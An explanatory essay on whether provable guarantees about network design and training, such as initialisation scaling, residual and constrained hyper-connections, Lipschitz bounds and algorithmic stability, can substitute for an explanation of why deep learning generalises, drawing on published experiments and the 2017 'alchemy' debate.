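# Can Provable Guarantees About Neural Network Design Replace an Understanding of Why Deep Learning Works?

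## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most present-day artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to language models. Practitioners pick a large adjustable function, called a neural network, and have a computer adjust it against examples until its outputs are right, rather than writing rules for recognising a cat or continuing a sentence. The resulting systems also do well on examples not used in the adjustment, much better than one would expect from the standard mathematics of learning, and there is no agreed explanation of why. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026) still described the question as hotly debated among computer scientists and statisticians.

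Mathematicians have proved many theorems about neural networks. Some follow from a network's design, some from how it is trained, and some from the size of the finished model. The dispute is over whether such theorems can replace an explanation of why deep learning works, which nobody yet has.

An engineer builds a network to sort photographs of animals. Each photograph passes through a hundred stages as a list of numbers, and after every stage the network rescales the list to a fixed overall size. The numbers therefore cannot grow out of control or fade to nothing. This is an architectural guarantee, meaning that it follows from how the network is built and holds whatever the network learns. Once trained, the network sorts new photographs with 96 per cent accuracy. The guarantee cannot explain that accuracy, because it would also hold if the engineer had randomly shuffled the labels on the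 training photographs, and the resulting network would sort new photographs no better than chance.

Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, ran that shuffling experiment on standard image classifiers and concluded that whatever makes a network succeed on new data must differ from what makes it easy to train. They also removed batch normalisation, a widely used rescaling step, from one classifier. Training became less steady, but performance on new pictures changed by only 3 to 4 per cent. This result comes from one network on one small collection of pictures. The engineer could also fairly reply that without such a step she might never have got a hundred-stage network to train. But that would explain how she obtained the network, not why it works, which is what her colleague asked.

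### Networks, training and error

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The multipliers in those sums are called weights, and the layer's outputs are called activations. In a network that identifies animals in photographs, the first list holds the brightness of the pixels and the last holds a score for each kind of animal. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, and a large network has billions of them.

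Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the current outputs miss the right answers, and the computer works out, for every weight, how a small increase would change the loss. That collection of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step downhill, then repeats:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most practitioners use a stochastic version, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples each time. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nothing in this procedure is hidden. Anyone can write down the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and record every weight at every step. On their account the obstacle to understanding is the sheer complexity of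 how these ingredients interact.

The training error is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong on fresh examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. If the engineer's network misclassifies 1 per cent of her 10,000 training photographs and 4 per cent of new ones, the gap is 3 percentage points. Classical statistics suggests that the gap should be far larger. Batterman and Woodward (2025) set out the reasoning in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*: a network often has many more weights than training examples, so it can fit every chance pattern in the training set, and a model that has fitted such patterns should do badly on new examples.

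A generalisation bound is a theorem that caps the gap, or the test error itself. Its attraction is that one can typically compute the cap from the training set, as Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, note, without seeing any new examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give a general form for such theorems, of which a common case is

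generalisation gap ≤ C / √m

Here m is the number of training examples, and C, the capacity, measures how complicated the learning method or the data are. Much of the field's effort goes into finding a better C. The inequality holds with a stated probability, say 99 per cent, because the engineer may by chance have collected an untypical set of photographs.

With 10,000 photographs, √m is 100. If C is 5, the gap is at most 0.05, so the test error is at most 6 per cent. If C is 300, the gap is at most 3, and the theorem caps the test error at 301 per cent. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no network can have an error above 100 per cent. The engineer would need more than 90,000 photographs to bring the cap below 100 per cent. Even a cap of 60 per cent would not guarantee that the network chooses between two animals better than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. Dziugaite,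 Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, observed that most of the bounds then in the literature were vacuous when calculated with real numbers.

A small gap does not imply a low error. A network that answers "cat" to every photograph is useless, but its gap is close to zero because it is about as wrong on the training set as on new pictures. These definitions also assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If the engineer trained on daylight photographs and her customers take theirs at night, the mismatch is called distribution shift, and a bound on the gap no longer applies as it stands.

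### Three properties that share the name "stability"

Much of the argument turns on stability, and people use the word for three different properties.

A network has signal stability when neither its activations nor its gradients explode or vanish as they pass through its layers. Layers act one after another, so their effects multiply. If each of fifty layers enlarges the signal by a tenth, the signal leaves about 117 times as large as it entered. If each shrinks it by a tenth, about half a per cent remains. The gradient travels back through the same layers during training and can grow or shrink in the same way. When it explodes or vanishes, the weights receive no usable correction.

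Algorithmic stability is a property of the training procedure. A procedure is algorithmically stable if replacing any one of the 10,000 photographs and training again gives a network whose loss on any given photograph differs only slightly from the first network's. Of the three properties, this one has the most direct mathematical tie to generalisation. Zhang and colleagues note that its weakest form is equivalent to a bound on the generalisation error, but that this form has been hard to use.

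The remaining property is how much the finished network's output can change when its input, such as a photograph, changes slightly. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. With a constant of 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. This matters in practice because small alterations to a picture, whether in the digital file or on the physical object, can degrade a classifier's performance. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) described this problem as not yet fully understood in theory.

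A network can easily have one of these properties without another. The network that always answers "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and a training procedure that always returns that network is perfectly stable when a training example is replaced, but neither is useful. Signal stability also doesn't protect against small changes to a picture. Two nearly identical photographs can both produce activations of the proper size at every layer, and the network can still label one a dog and the other a wolf. Anyone drawing a conclusion about generalisation from a proof of "stability" therefore needs to check which property was proved.

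### Certifying, designing, explaining

Whether a theorem can replace understanding depends on what the understanding is for. A theory of deep learning might certify that a network performs well, guide the design of better networks, or explain why networks work and predict what they will do when conditions change.

Certifying a network has never strictly required understanding why it works. The engineer can set aside a few thousand photographs before training, count the finished network's errors on them, and use elementary statistics to get a tight upper limit on its error rate, called a holdout bound. A theorem about the design or the training procedure can "substitute" here only by giving comparable assurance, perhaps without using up examples. Dziugaite and colleagues grant that the holdout figure is a sharp estimate but call it "essentially silent" as a theory, because it depends on every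 detail of one set of weights and one source of data. The engineer learns from it that her network is 96 per cent accurate, but not what would happen if she doubled its depth.

A theorem succeeds as a design guide if engineers who follow it find good networks sooner than those who use trial and error. A bound that is useless as a certificate can still be a useful guide if it ranks the options correctly. Which ranking matters depends on the decision. Valle-Pérez and Louis remark that someone choosing an architecture needs a bound that tracks differences between architectures, while someone deciding how much data to collect needs one that scales correctly with the size of the training set. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that it currently plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning.

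An explanation is the hardest thing for a theorem to replace, since the theorem has to deliver what the explanation would have delivered. Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven things to ask of a theory of generalisation error. Three are what one would want from a certificate, namely that the predicted error is close to the true error, can be computed efficiently, and rests on a rigorous proof. The other four are closer to what one would want from an explanation, namely that the predicted error changes as the true error does when the data become more complex, the training set grows, the architecture changes, or the training algorithm changes. A bound might do well on either group and badly on the other.

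### A working test of explanation

Those last four requirements match an idea in the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents the account, a good explanation lets one answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Coulomb's law explains the electric field around a long straight charged wire partly because the same law gives the field for a wire bent into a loop. The account also excludes irrelevant facts. Birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

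Applied to deep learning, this means that an account explains a network's success to the extent that one can work out from it which changes to the data, the architecture or the training would alter the result, and in which direction. The engineer's theorem fails this test because it holds for both true and shuffled labels, so one cannot derive from it that shuffling would ruin the network. A loose generalisation bound does somewhat better. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such bounds help to explain why networks often improve with more data, and in the formula above a larger m does lower the cap. A lower cap does not guarantee a lower error, however, so some further argument has to connect the two. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) requires at a minimum that a bound, however large numerically, shrink with more data as the observed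 error does, but some published bounds grow instead.

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the test with a support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes with a flat boundary, placed to leave the widest possible margin on either side. Suppose each input is a list of p numbers and there are n training examples. When n is much larger than p, the boundary's fit to the training data is enough to explain why it works on new data, because any boundary that fit the training data would probably do so too. The explanation doesn't need the wide margin. If p grows well past n and the machine still performs well, that explanation fails, and one based on the margin may succeed.

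Another bound is based on the overall size of the learned weights, and it may agree well with measured error. But halving every weight after training halves the bound while leaving the decision boundary unchanged, so the predictions and the error stay the same. Weight size therefore accompanies good performance under ordinary training but does not cause it.

No theory holds under every conceivable change, so the test is how wide a range of changes an account covers. Hooke's law, for example, describes a spring correctly until someone stretches it too far. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) draws a related contrast between narrow hypotheses made to fit one odd finding and broad theories that researchers can revise or refute when odd findings turn up.

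Some philosophers would object that the test is biased towards causal explanations, and that good explanations need not be causal. Physicists, for example, explain why very different materials behave similarly near a critical point by showing that the microscopic details do not matter. The objection has some merit, but such an explanation still identifies which changes would make no difference, and that can count in its favour under the test.

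The dispute concerns explanations of deep learning in general. Batterman and Woodward distinguish the question of why deep networks generalise from the question of why a particular network labelled a particular photograph a dog, which belongs to research on interpretable AI. They doubt that answering one would automatically answer the other.

### The alchemy exchange of 2017

The argument became public in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, declared that machine learning had "become alchemy" while accepting an award for work that had stood the test of time, as Synced (2017) reported. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge was insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that engineering nearly always comes before theory, as the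 steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before optics. He also said that researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, because there was no guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks already worked well. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

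In his reply, *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods were important and wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He thought the problem was teaching. Practitioners discussed whole models at once, which looked like magic to newcomers, and he wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let people pass on what they had learned. In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and his co-author Benjamin Recht explained that by rigour they chiefly meant better experiments, with controls, like those a physicist runs, and only secondarily more theory. They wanted "Because it worked" to be the justification of last resort. Their example concerns network design. Engineers adjust architectures until gradient descent can fit them, so an optimiser that lowers training error faster can leave such a network with a higher test error.

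So neither man was asking for more guarantees. LeCun thought that demanding them had once done real damage, and Rahimi wanted small, checkable pieces of understanding, some of which might be theorems. LeCun's historical examples are good evidence that a technology can flourish before anyone explains it. They are weaker evidence that it can do without an explanation permanently, since in each case the theory eventually arrived and engineers used it. LeCun himself called understanding a good thing. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* reports that many people still regard deep learning as alchemy, and adds that the success of simply making models larger has weakened the incentive to explain them.

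### The main views

Advocates of architectural guarantees hold that a property proved from the design is worth more than a plausible explanation of why the design works, because the proof covers every set of weights that training could produce. Advocates of algorithmic stability focus on the training procedure. They argue that if no single example can change the result much, the network cannot be relying on memorised examples and should do about as well on new examples as on the training data. Critics of generalisation bounds reply that the familiar bounds are vacuous, or move in the wrong direction when conditions change, and therefore explain nothing about real networks.

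Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the critics have been looking at the wrong theorems and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. Decades-old bounds already cap the error on new data by the training error plus a term that is small when the model compresses to a small file. Batterman and Woodward think the missing part of the explanation is the structure of the data. Worst-case theory allows for any data, while real images have a regular structure that networks are well suited to pick up. Simon and colleagues want a physics-like theory, learning mechanics, that accurately predicts the average course of training, and they give up worst-case guarantees to get it. Others take the practical view that a network with a long enough record of working needs no explanation.

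## The case for building stability into the architecture

Some failures in deep networks have nothing to do with what the network learns. An exploding signal, for instance, ruins training whether the network classifies images or generates text. The cause is arithmetic, and an engineer can remove it with arithmetic before collecting any data, without a theory of learning. This is the best argument for architectural guarantees, and several standard parts of modern networks support it.

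### Choosing the starting weights

The size of the random starting weights matters a great deal. In a layer with n inputs, each output begins as a weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the engineer draws every weight independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance s². The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical weight has size s. Squaring y produces terms such as w₁²x₁² and cross terms such as w₁w₂x₁x₂. The cross terms average out to zero, because the weights are independent and each has mean zero. That leaves

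average of y² = s² × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) = n × s² × average of the squared inputs

Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the signal by ns². With n = 1,000 inputs and weights of variance s² = 1, the typical size of the signal grows by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, at every layer, and by 10¹⁵ over ten layers. Setting s² to 1/n makes the factor exactly 1, which is why engineers scale the initial weights according to the number of inputs.

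Many layers then replace negative sums with zero. This removes half of the mean square on average, since y is as likely to be negative as positive. Kaiming He and colleagues worked out in 2015 that the weights in such layers need a variance of 2/n. For 1,000 inputs, a typical weight is about 0.045. The same calculation applies to the gradient, which travels back through the same weights, but with the number of outputs in place of the number of inputs.

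Small errors in the size of the weights compound across layers. If the engineer makes the typical weight 10 per cent too large, each layer multiplies the size of the signal by 1.1, and sixty layers multiply it by 1.1⁶⁰, or about 300.

The derivation covers only the start of training. Once the weights begin to adapt to the data, they are no longer independent, so the cross terms may not cancel. Maximal update parameterisation extends this kind of reasoning to the size of the training steps. Designers also want a guarantee that holds at every training step, whatever the weights are.

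### Residual connections

A residual connection provides part of that. Each layer adds its output to what it received, instead of passing on its output alone:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

Here x(l) is the list of numbers entering layer l, and F is whatever that layer computes. Applying the rule repeatedly, from layer l up to a later layer L, gives

x(L) = x(l) + the outputs of all the layers from l to L−1

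The list x(l) reaches layer L unchanged along the direct route, with a gain of exactly 1, whereas an ordinary stack of layers would multiply it by one gain after another. The gradient has the same direct route back. Engineers call this route the residual stream, and it is a basic part of today's large language models. The layer outputs in the sum can still be large, so the design does not bound the total.

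### Hyper-connections

In 2024 Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which widen the residual stream. The network carries several parallel streams, usually four, which can come to hold different contents. Each layer has three small sets of learned multipliers. Its read gates combine the four streams into one input for the layer, its write gates distribute the layer's output over the four streams, and a four-by-four mixing matrix H blends the streams with one another:

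new streams = H × old streams + write gates × F(read gates × old streams)

The network recomputes these multipliers for each token (a word or word fragment). The extra arithmetic is small because the mixing matrix has only sixteen entries, while each stream typically contains thousands of numbers.

With the mixing matrix, the direct route no longer has a gain of 1, because a signal from layer l is multiplied by every mixing matrix on its way to layer L. For example, a network with two streams might use a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) at every layer. If both streams start with the value 1, both carry 1.1 after one layer and about 300 after sixty. Every entry of this matrix is below 1, and the training procedure does not prevent the network from learning it.

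*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, offers a remedy. The name stands for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, where the manifold is the set of matrices that the design permits. The design requires every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1.

Each row adds up to 1, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old streams and cannot exceed the largest of them. Each column also adds up to 1, so the total across the streams stays the same. For example, the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) turns streams holding 3 and 1 into streams holding 2.6 and 1.4, which still add up to 4. The gradient passes back through the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, so the matrix averages the gradient too and cannot amplify it.

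The product of any number of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so a stack of sixty layers keeps the property. If **1** is a column of ones, each row of a matrix A adds up to 1 exactly when A**1** = **1**. If B**1** = **1** as well, then (AB)**1** = A(B**1**) = A**1** = **1**, so each row of AB also adds up to 1. The same argument works for columns, and the product of matrices without negative entries has no negative entries.

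Such a matrix also cannot increase the Euclidean length of a vector. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length, and a weighted average of vectors of equal length is never longer than they are. The matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, is therefore at most 1. All of this holds for any weights and any data.

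Training produces arbitrary numbers, which the network has to convert into a doubly stochastic matrix. It exponentiates them to make them positive, then uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, which divides each column by its sum, divides each row by its sum, and repeats. Starting from a positive matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), one round leaves column sums of 0.97 and 1.03, and a second brings both within 0.1 per cent of 1. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives the underlying theorem, published by Sinkhorn in 1964, that suitable scalings of the rows and columns make any square matrix of positive numbers doubly stochastic. Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds.

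### What DeepSeek measured

The main experiment compared three language models with 27 billion weights each. One used ordinary residual connections, one used unconstrained hyper-connections, and one used hyper-connections with the constraint. Each model has 30 blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, so a signal passes through 60 mixing matrices, one per step.

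Xie and colleagues found that the combined mixing matrices in the unconstrained model had a gain of up to about 3,000. Average growth of 14 per cent per step, compounded over sixty steps, is enough to produce that. The training loss surged at around training step 12,000 of 50,000, and the gradients became erratic at the same time. With the constraint, the largest gain was about 1.6, the surge disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's.

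| Benchmark | Ordinary | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
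| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The constrained model beat the unconstrained one on seven of the eight tests. Its lead in training loss narrowed only slightly as the models grew from 3 billion weights to 9 billion and then 27 billion. It took 6.7 per cent longer to train, after the team had rewritten much of the low-level code.

The unconstrained model also beat the ordinary one on every test, despite its gain of 3,000. At this size the instability did some harm but didn't outweigh the benefit. In experiments on much smaller models, it cancelled the benefit. Yang and Gao (2026) found in *mHC-lite* that unconstrained hyper-connections did slightly worse than ordinary residual connections at the largest size they tried, 0.36 billion weights. On one collection of web text, the loss on unseen text was 3.244 with unconstrained hyper-connections, 3.240 with ordinary residual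 connections, and 3.204 with constrained hyper-connections.

DeepSeek then used the design in its main product. According to its technical report (DeepSeek, 2026), both versions of DeepSeek-V4 use constrained hyper-connections with four streams and 20 rounds of normalisation, and the larger version has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek was able to build in a property that readers can check with a few lines of algebra, without anyone first having to explain how language models learn.

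### The layers in between

The guarantee covers the mixing matrices but not the attention and feed-forward layers, which add to the streams at every step. DeepSeek-V4 had trouble in those layers. DeepSeek reports notable instability during training, with repeated spikes in the loss. Engineers could restore an earlier state of the model, but the spikes came back.

DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Each of these layers contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism that sends each token to a few of them. The routing seemed to make the extreme values worse. Choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the weights whenever a spike occurred helped. Clamping certain values inside the experts, for instance to the range from −10 to 10, also helped. DeepSeek says that why these measures work is still an open question.

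The clamp gives some support to the case for guarantees, because it holds by construction. But the engineers worked out where to put it by watching a training run go wrong, not from a theorem.

The guarantee prevents growth and preserves the average of the streams, but it also lets the differences between them die away. In the example above, mixing changed the streams from 3 and 1 to 2.6 and 1.4, reducing the difference from 2 to 1.2. Each further layer multiplies the difference by 0.6, so after sixty layers less than a ten-trillionth of it remains. Unless other layers add new differences to the streams, the network ends up carrying identical copies. *cmHC* (2026) examines this danger and finds that the opposite one, which the theorem also allows, occurs in practice. The trained matrices tend to stay close to the reordering they started from, usually the one that leaves every stream in place,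 so the streams hardly mix.

### The error that twenty rounds leave behind

The proofs above assume matrices that are exactly doubly stochastic, but a fixed number of rounds produces only an approximation. Yang and Gao give an example in which the approximation is bad, a matrix with rows (½, α, α), (½, α, α) and (α, 1, 1), where α is 10⁻¹³. The procedure should end near the rows (½, ¼, ¼), (½, ¼, ¼) and (0, ½, ½). After 20 rounds the bottom row has settled, but the two upper rows are still near (0.91, 0.045, 0.045). The first column therefore adds up to 1.82 instead of 1 (the paper misprints this as 1.92), and each of the others to 0.59. Each round multiplies the tiny entries in the upper rows by only about four until they become sizeable, so 20 rounds are barely enough for entries that start at 10⁻¹³. Four more rounds would bring the first column to about 1.02.

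In Yang and Gao's models, about 28 per cent of the matrices entering the procedure were of this kind, with a largest entry at least 10¹³ times the smallest. After 20 rounds, the column sums of single matrices differed from 1 by up to 100 per cent. For the product of all the matrices in a 24-layer network, the difference reached 220 per cent, a column sum of 3.2. The difference was smaller in a 6-layer network, and Yang and Gao warn of larger ones in networks with more than 24 layers.

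Their figures are higher than the 1.6 that Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek found, partly because they looked at each token separately, while the DeepSeek team averaged over the tokens in a sequence. They also used their own version of the code and small models trained for only 10,000 steps.

The error grows with depth, but only up to a limit. Each round ends by normalising the rows, so the rows add up to 1 apart from rounding, and only the column sums are off. For example, with two streams, a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) has column sums of 1.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives column sums of 1.17 and 0.83, and after many layers they settle at 1.33 and 0.67. If the 10 per cent error compounded freely, it would grow to a factor of 300 over sixty layers.

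The general reason is that a product of matrices whose rows add up to 1 also has rows that add up to 1. With four streams, the entries of the product therefore add up to 4, and since none is negative, no column can add up to more than 4. However deep the network is, the mixing matrices can enlarge an entry of the gradient at most fourfold, and the spectral norm of their product is at most 2. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the proofs, but both the 1.6 and the 3.2 lie within it.

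Yang and Gao's design, mHC-lite, removes the error. Four streams have only 24 possible orderings, so the network learns 24 non-negative weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the 24 permutation matrices. The result is exactly doubly stochastic without repeated normalisation. In six comparisons on unseen text, mHC-lite had lower loss in three, equal loss in one and higher loss in two. Its gradients were a little steadier. On this evidence, meeting the theorem's condition exactly did little to improve what the models learned.

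### Where the improvement came from

A reader might conclude from the benchmark gains in DeepSeek's table that controlled mixing makes a better model. Xie and colleagues had some evidence that mixing itself helps. In a preliminary test without the constraint, the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total improvement in loss.

In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of the design separately in models with 15 billion weights. The ordinary model averaged 52.4 on five benchmarks, and the constrained design averaged 55.0. Removing the mixing and keeping only the learned read and write gates gave 55.4, while combining the learned gates with unconstrained mixing gave 56.2. Differences of a point or less may be due to chance, but the pattern was similar in models with 30 billion weights, where the average over fourteen benchmarks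 was 59.3 for the ordinary model, 62.9 with constrained mixing and 62.8 without any mixing. Most of the constrained design's improvement therefore comes from the gates, and the constraint that makes mixing safe also removes most of its benefit.

One of their tests shows why. They fixed the gates so that every layer read the plain average of the four streams and wrote its output equally to all four. This model had a loss of 1.660 with unconstrained mixing and, with constrained mixing, a loss of 1.678, exactly the same as the ordinary model. The theorem explains the match, because a doubly stochastic matrix leaves the average of the streams unchanged. The layers read only that average, so the network computes what an ordinary residual network would compute. Here the guarantee partly explains the result in the interventionist sense, because we can use it to derive that a particular change will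 make no difference.

The same team ran a stress test on models with 230 billion weights, at ten times the usual learning rate. The size of the gradient in the constrained design spiked to about 1.9 million, while the version without mixing remained steady. Leaving every stream unchanged is the same as multiplying by the identity matrix, which is doubly stochastic, so DeepSeek's theorem covers both versions and did not predict that one would fail this test. The team's simplified design, which drops the mixing and reduces memory traffic, adds 2.4 per cent to training time at the largest width they tried, compared with about 7 per cent for DeepSeek's.

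### A bound on the whole network

If the trouble comes from parts that the theorem leaves out, one response is to cover every part. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (July 2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues tried this with the transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models. They wanted to keep an upper bound on the entire network's Lipschitz constant throughout training.

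The method bounds how much a network can stretch distances by multiplying the bounds for its individual operations. If one operation stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For multiplication by a weight matrix, the maximum factor is the matrix's spectral norm. After every training step, the researchers therefore shrink any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen cap. Some of their methods scale down the whole matrix, and others reduce the stretching only in directions where it is too large. They combine the caps with Muon, a training algorithm whose steps have a known maximum size, and prove for one of their methods that the spectral norms then never exceed the cap.

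Standard transformers contain parts that defeat such a calculation. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so the team changed the way it scales its scores and kept track of how large the activations could become. Residual connections cause trouble too. If a layer simply returns its input, adding the output to the input doubles the signal, and sixty such layers multiply it by 10¹⁸. For a network of N layers the team used a weighted average instead:

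new x = (N−1)/N × x + 1/N × F(x)

If F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole step. They also removed the usual normalisation steps.

On a small collection of Shakespeare's text the result was encouraging. A transformer with a constant below 2 predicted the next piece of text correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, although the baseline may have been poorly tuned. On general internet text, with 145 million weights, the price was much higher:

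| Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Accuracy on the next token | Largest activation | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary baseline) | 39.4% | 148,480 | 0.7 billion |
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 | 0.7 billion |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 | 0.7 billion |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 | 2.8 billion |

A bound of 10, which limits the change in output to 10 times the change in input, is informative, but the model that met it had little more than half the baseline's accuracy. To match the baseline, the team had to loosen the bound to 10²⁶⁴ and use four times as much training text. A bound that large rules out no instability of practical concern, so it is vacuous in the same way that some generalisation bounds are.

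The network behaved far better than its bound guarantees. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. The bound is loose because it multiplies the worst cases of each part, which do not all occur together in practice. The exact constant would be more useful, but it is very hard to compute.

Although the caps gave no useful guarantee about the accurate model, they did help to train it. A modified transformer without the usual normalisation trained smoothly with caps on its weights but diverged without them.

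Even a small Lipschitz constant is informative only when compared with the gaps between a classifier's final scores. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller but leaves every answer the same, because the highest score is still the highest. An engineer who knows both the constant and the gaps can certify that no small alteration to a photograph will change its label, which is a separate use of such bounds.

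### Convolution and translation

Designers can build in symmetry as well as stability. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. If an object in the picture moves one pixel to the right, so does the filter's response to it. This property, called translation equivariance, can be proved for the convolution itself, apart from effects at the edges of the picture. People have often given it as the reason convolutional networks work so well on images.

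Real convolutional networks contain other operations, and most of these networks shrink the picture as it passes through. Suppose a row of values reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps every second value, leaving 0, 0, 0. If the picture moves by one pixel, the row reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the network keeps 1, 1, 1, so a shift too small for a person to notice has turned all black into all white. This is called aliasing, and it happens when a pattern too fine for the coarser grid shows up as a different, coarser pattern. Replacing negative numbers with zero can also cause aliasing, because it puts sharp corners into the signal that the grid cannot represent faithfully.

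In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2023), Gruver, Finzi, Goldblum and Wilson measured equivariance in hundreds of trained image models and traced many of its failures to aliasing in ordinary network layers. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant to translation, whatever their design. After training, some vision transformers were more equivariant to translation than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has no comparable built-in symmetry, so it has to learn most of its translation equivariance from the data.

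The theorem about convolution still holds, but an engineer who chose a convolutional network because she needed translation equivariance might get less of it than from a design without that guarantee. She would have to measure the trained network to find out.

### What the design argument can claim

The case for architectural guarantees is strong when designers can isolate the cause of a failure. Weight scaling and residual connections dealt with an obstacle to training deep networks, and constrained mixing removed a surge in the loss that DeepSeek had measured. Each fix used a few lines of algebra to solve a problem that more data could not have solved, and the benefit carries over to any task.

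That generality also limits the claim. DeepSeek's theorem would hold equally for a model trained on text with its words in random order. Under the theorem, a matrix that leaves the streams unchanged is as safe as one that swaps them or one that averages them until they are identical. Designers still had to run experiments to learn which of these makes a good language model, and the results suggested that the gates matter, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem guarantees trainability in the sense that a particular obstacle will not stop gradient descent from fitting the data. The fitted network's accuracy on new data depends on what it has learned, and the proofs do not deal with that.

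## The case from training that depends little on any one example

Algorithmic stability takes into account the training data, which proofs about a network's design leave out. If replacing any one of the engineer's 10,000 photographs with another barely changes the trained network, its results on the training photographs should be a fair guide to its results on new ones.

### From one swap to the generalisation gap

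Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. Write A(S) for the network that training produces from the set S. The training procedure is uniformly stable with constant ε if

|loss of A(S) on z − loss of A(S′) on z| ≤ ε

for every training set S, every set S′ that differs from S in one example, and every test example z. Bousquet and Elisseeff remove an example instead of swapping it, which matters little: if a removal changes the loss by at most ε, a swap changes it by at most 2ε. They call a procedure stable only if ε shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Their weaker definitions replace some of these worst cases with averages.

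The definition does not depend on how many different functions the procedure could have produced. This makes it useful for methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new photograph the majority label among the most similar training photographs. Nearest neighbours can produce so many patterns of labels that theories based on counting them give no guarantee. But most swaps leave a given photograph's neighbours unchanged. Rogers and Wagner used this fact in 1978 to bound the method's error, as Bousquet and Elisseeff recount.

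The link to the generalisation gap, measured here in loss, can be shown in a few lines. The engineer draws her training set S and one more photograph, z′, from the same source. She then makes S′ by replacing a randomly chosen member of S with z′.

- A(S) did not train on z′, so its average loss on z′ is the expected test loss.
- A(S′) did train on z′. All the photographs come independently from one source, so z′ is a typical member of S′, and the average loss of A(S′) on z′ is the expected training loss.

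Subtracting gives

expected gap = average of (loss of A(S) on z′ − loss of A(S′) on z′)

The expected gap therefore equals the average change in a photograph's loss when that photograph is left out of training. If the procedure is uniformly stable, no such change exceeds ε, so the expected gap is at most ε.

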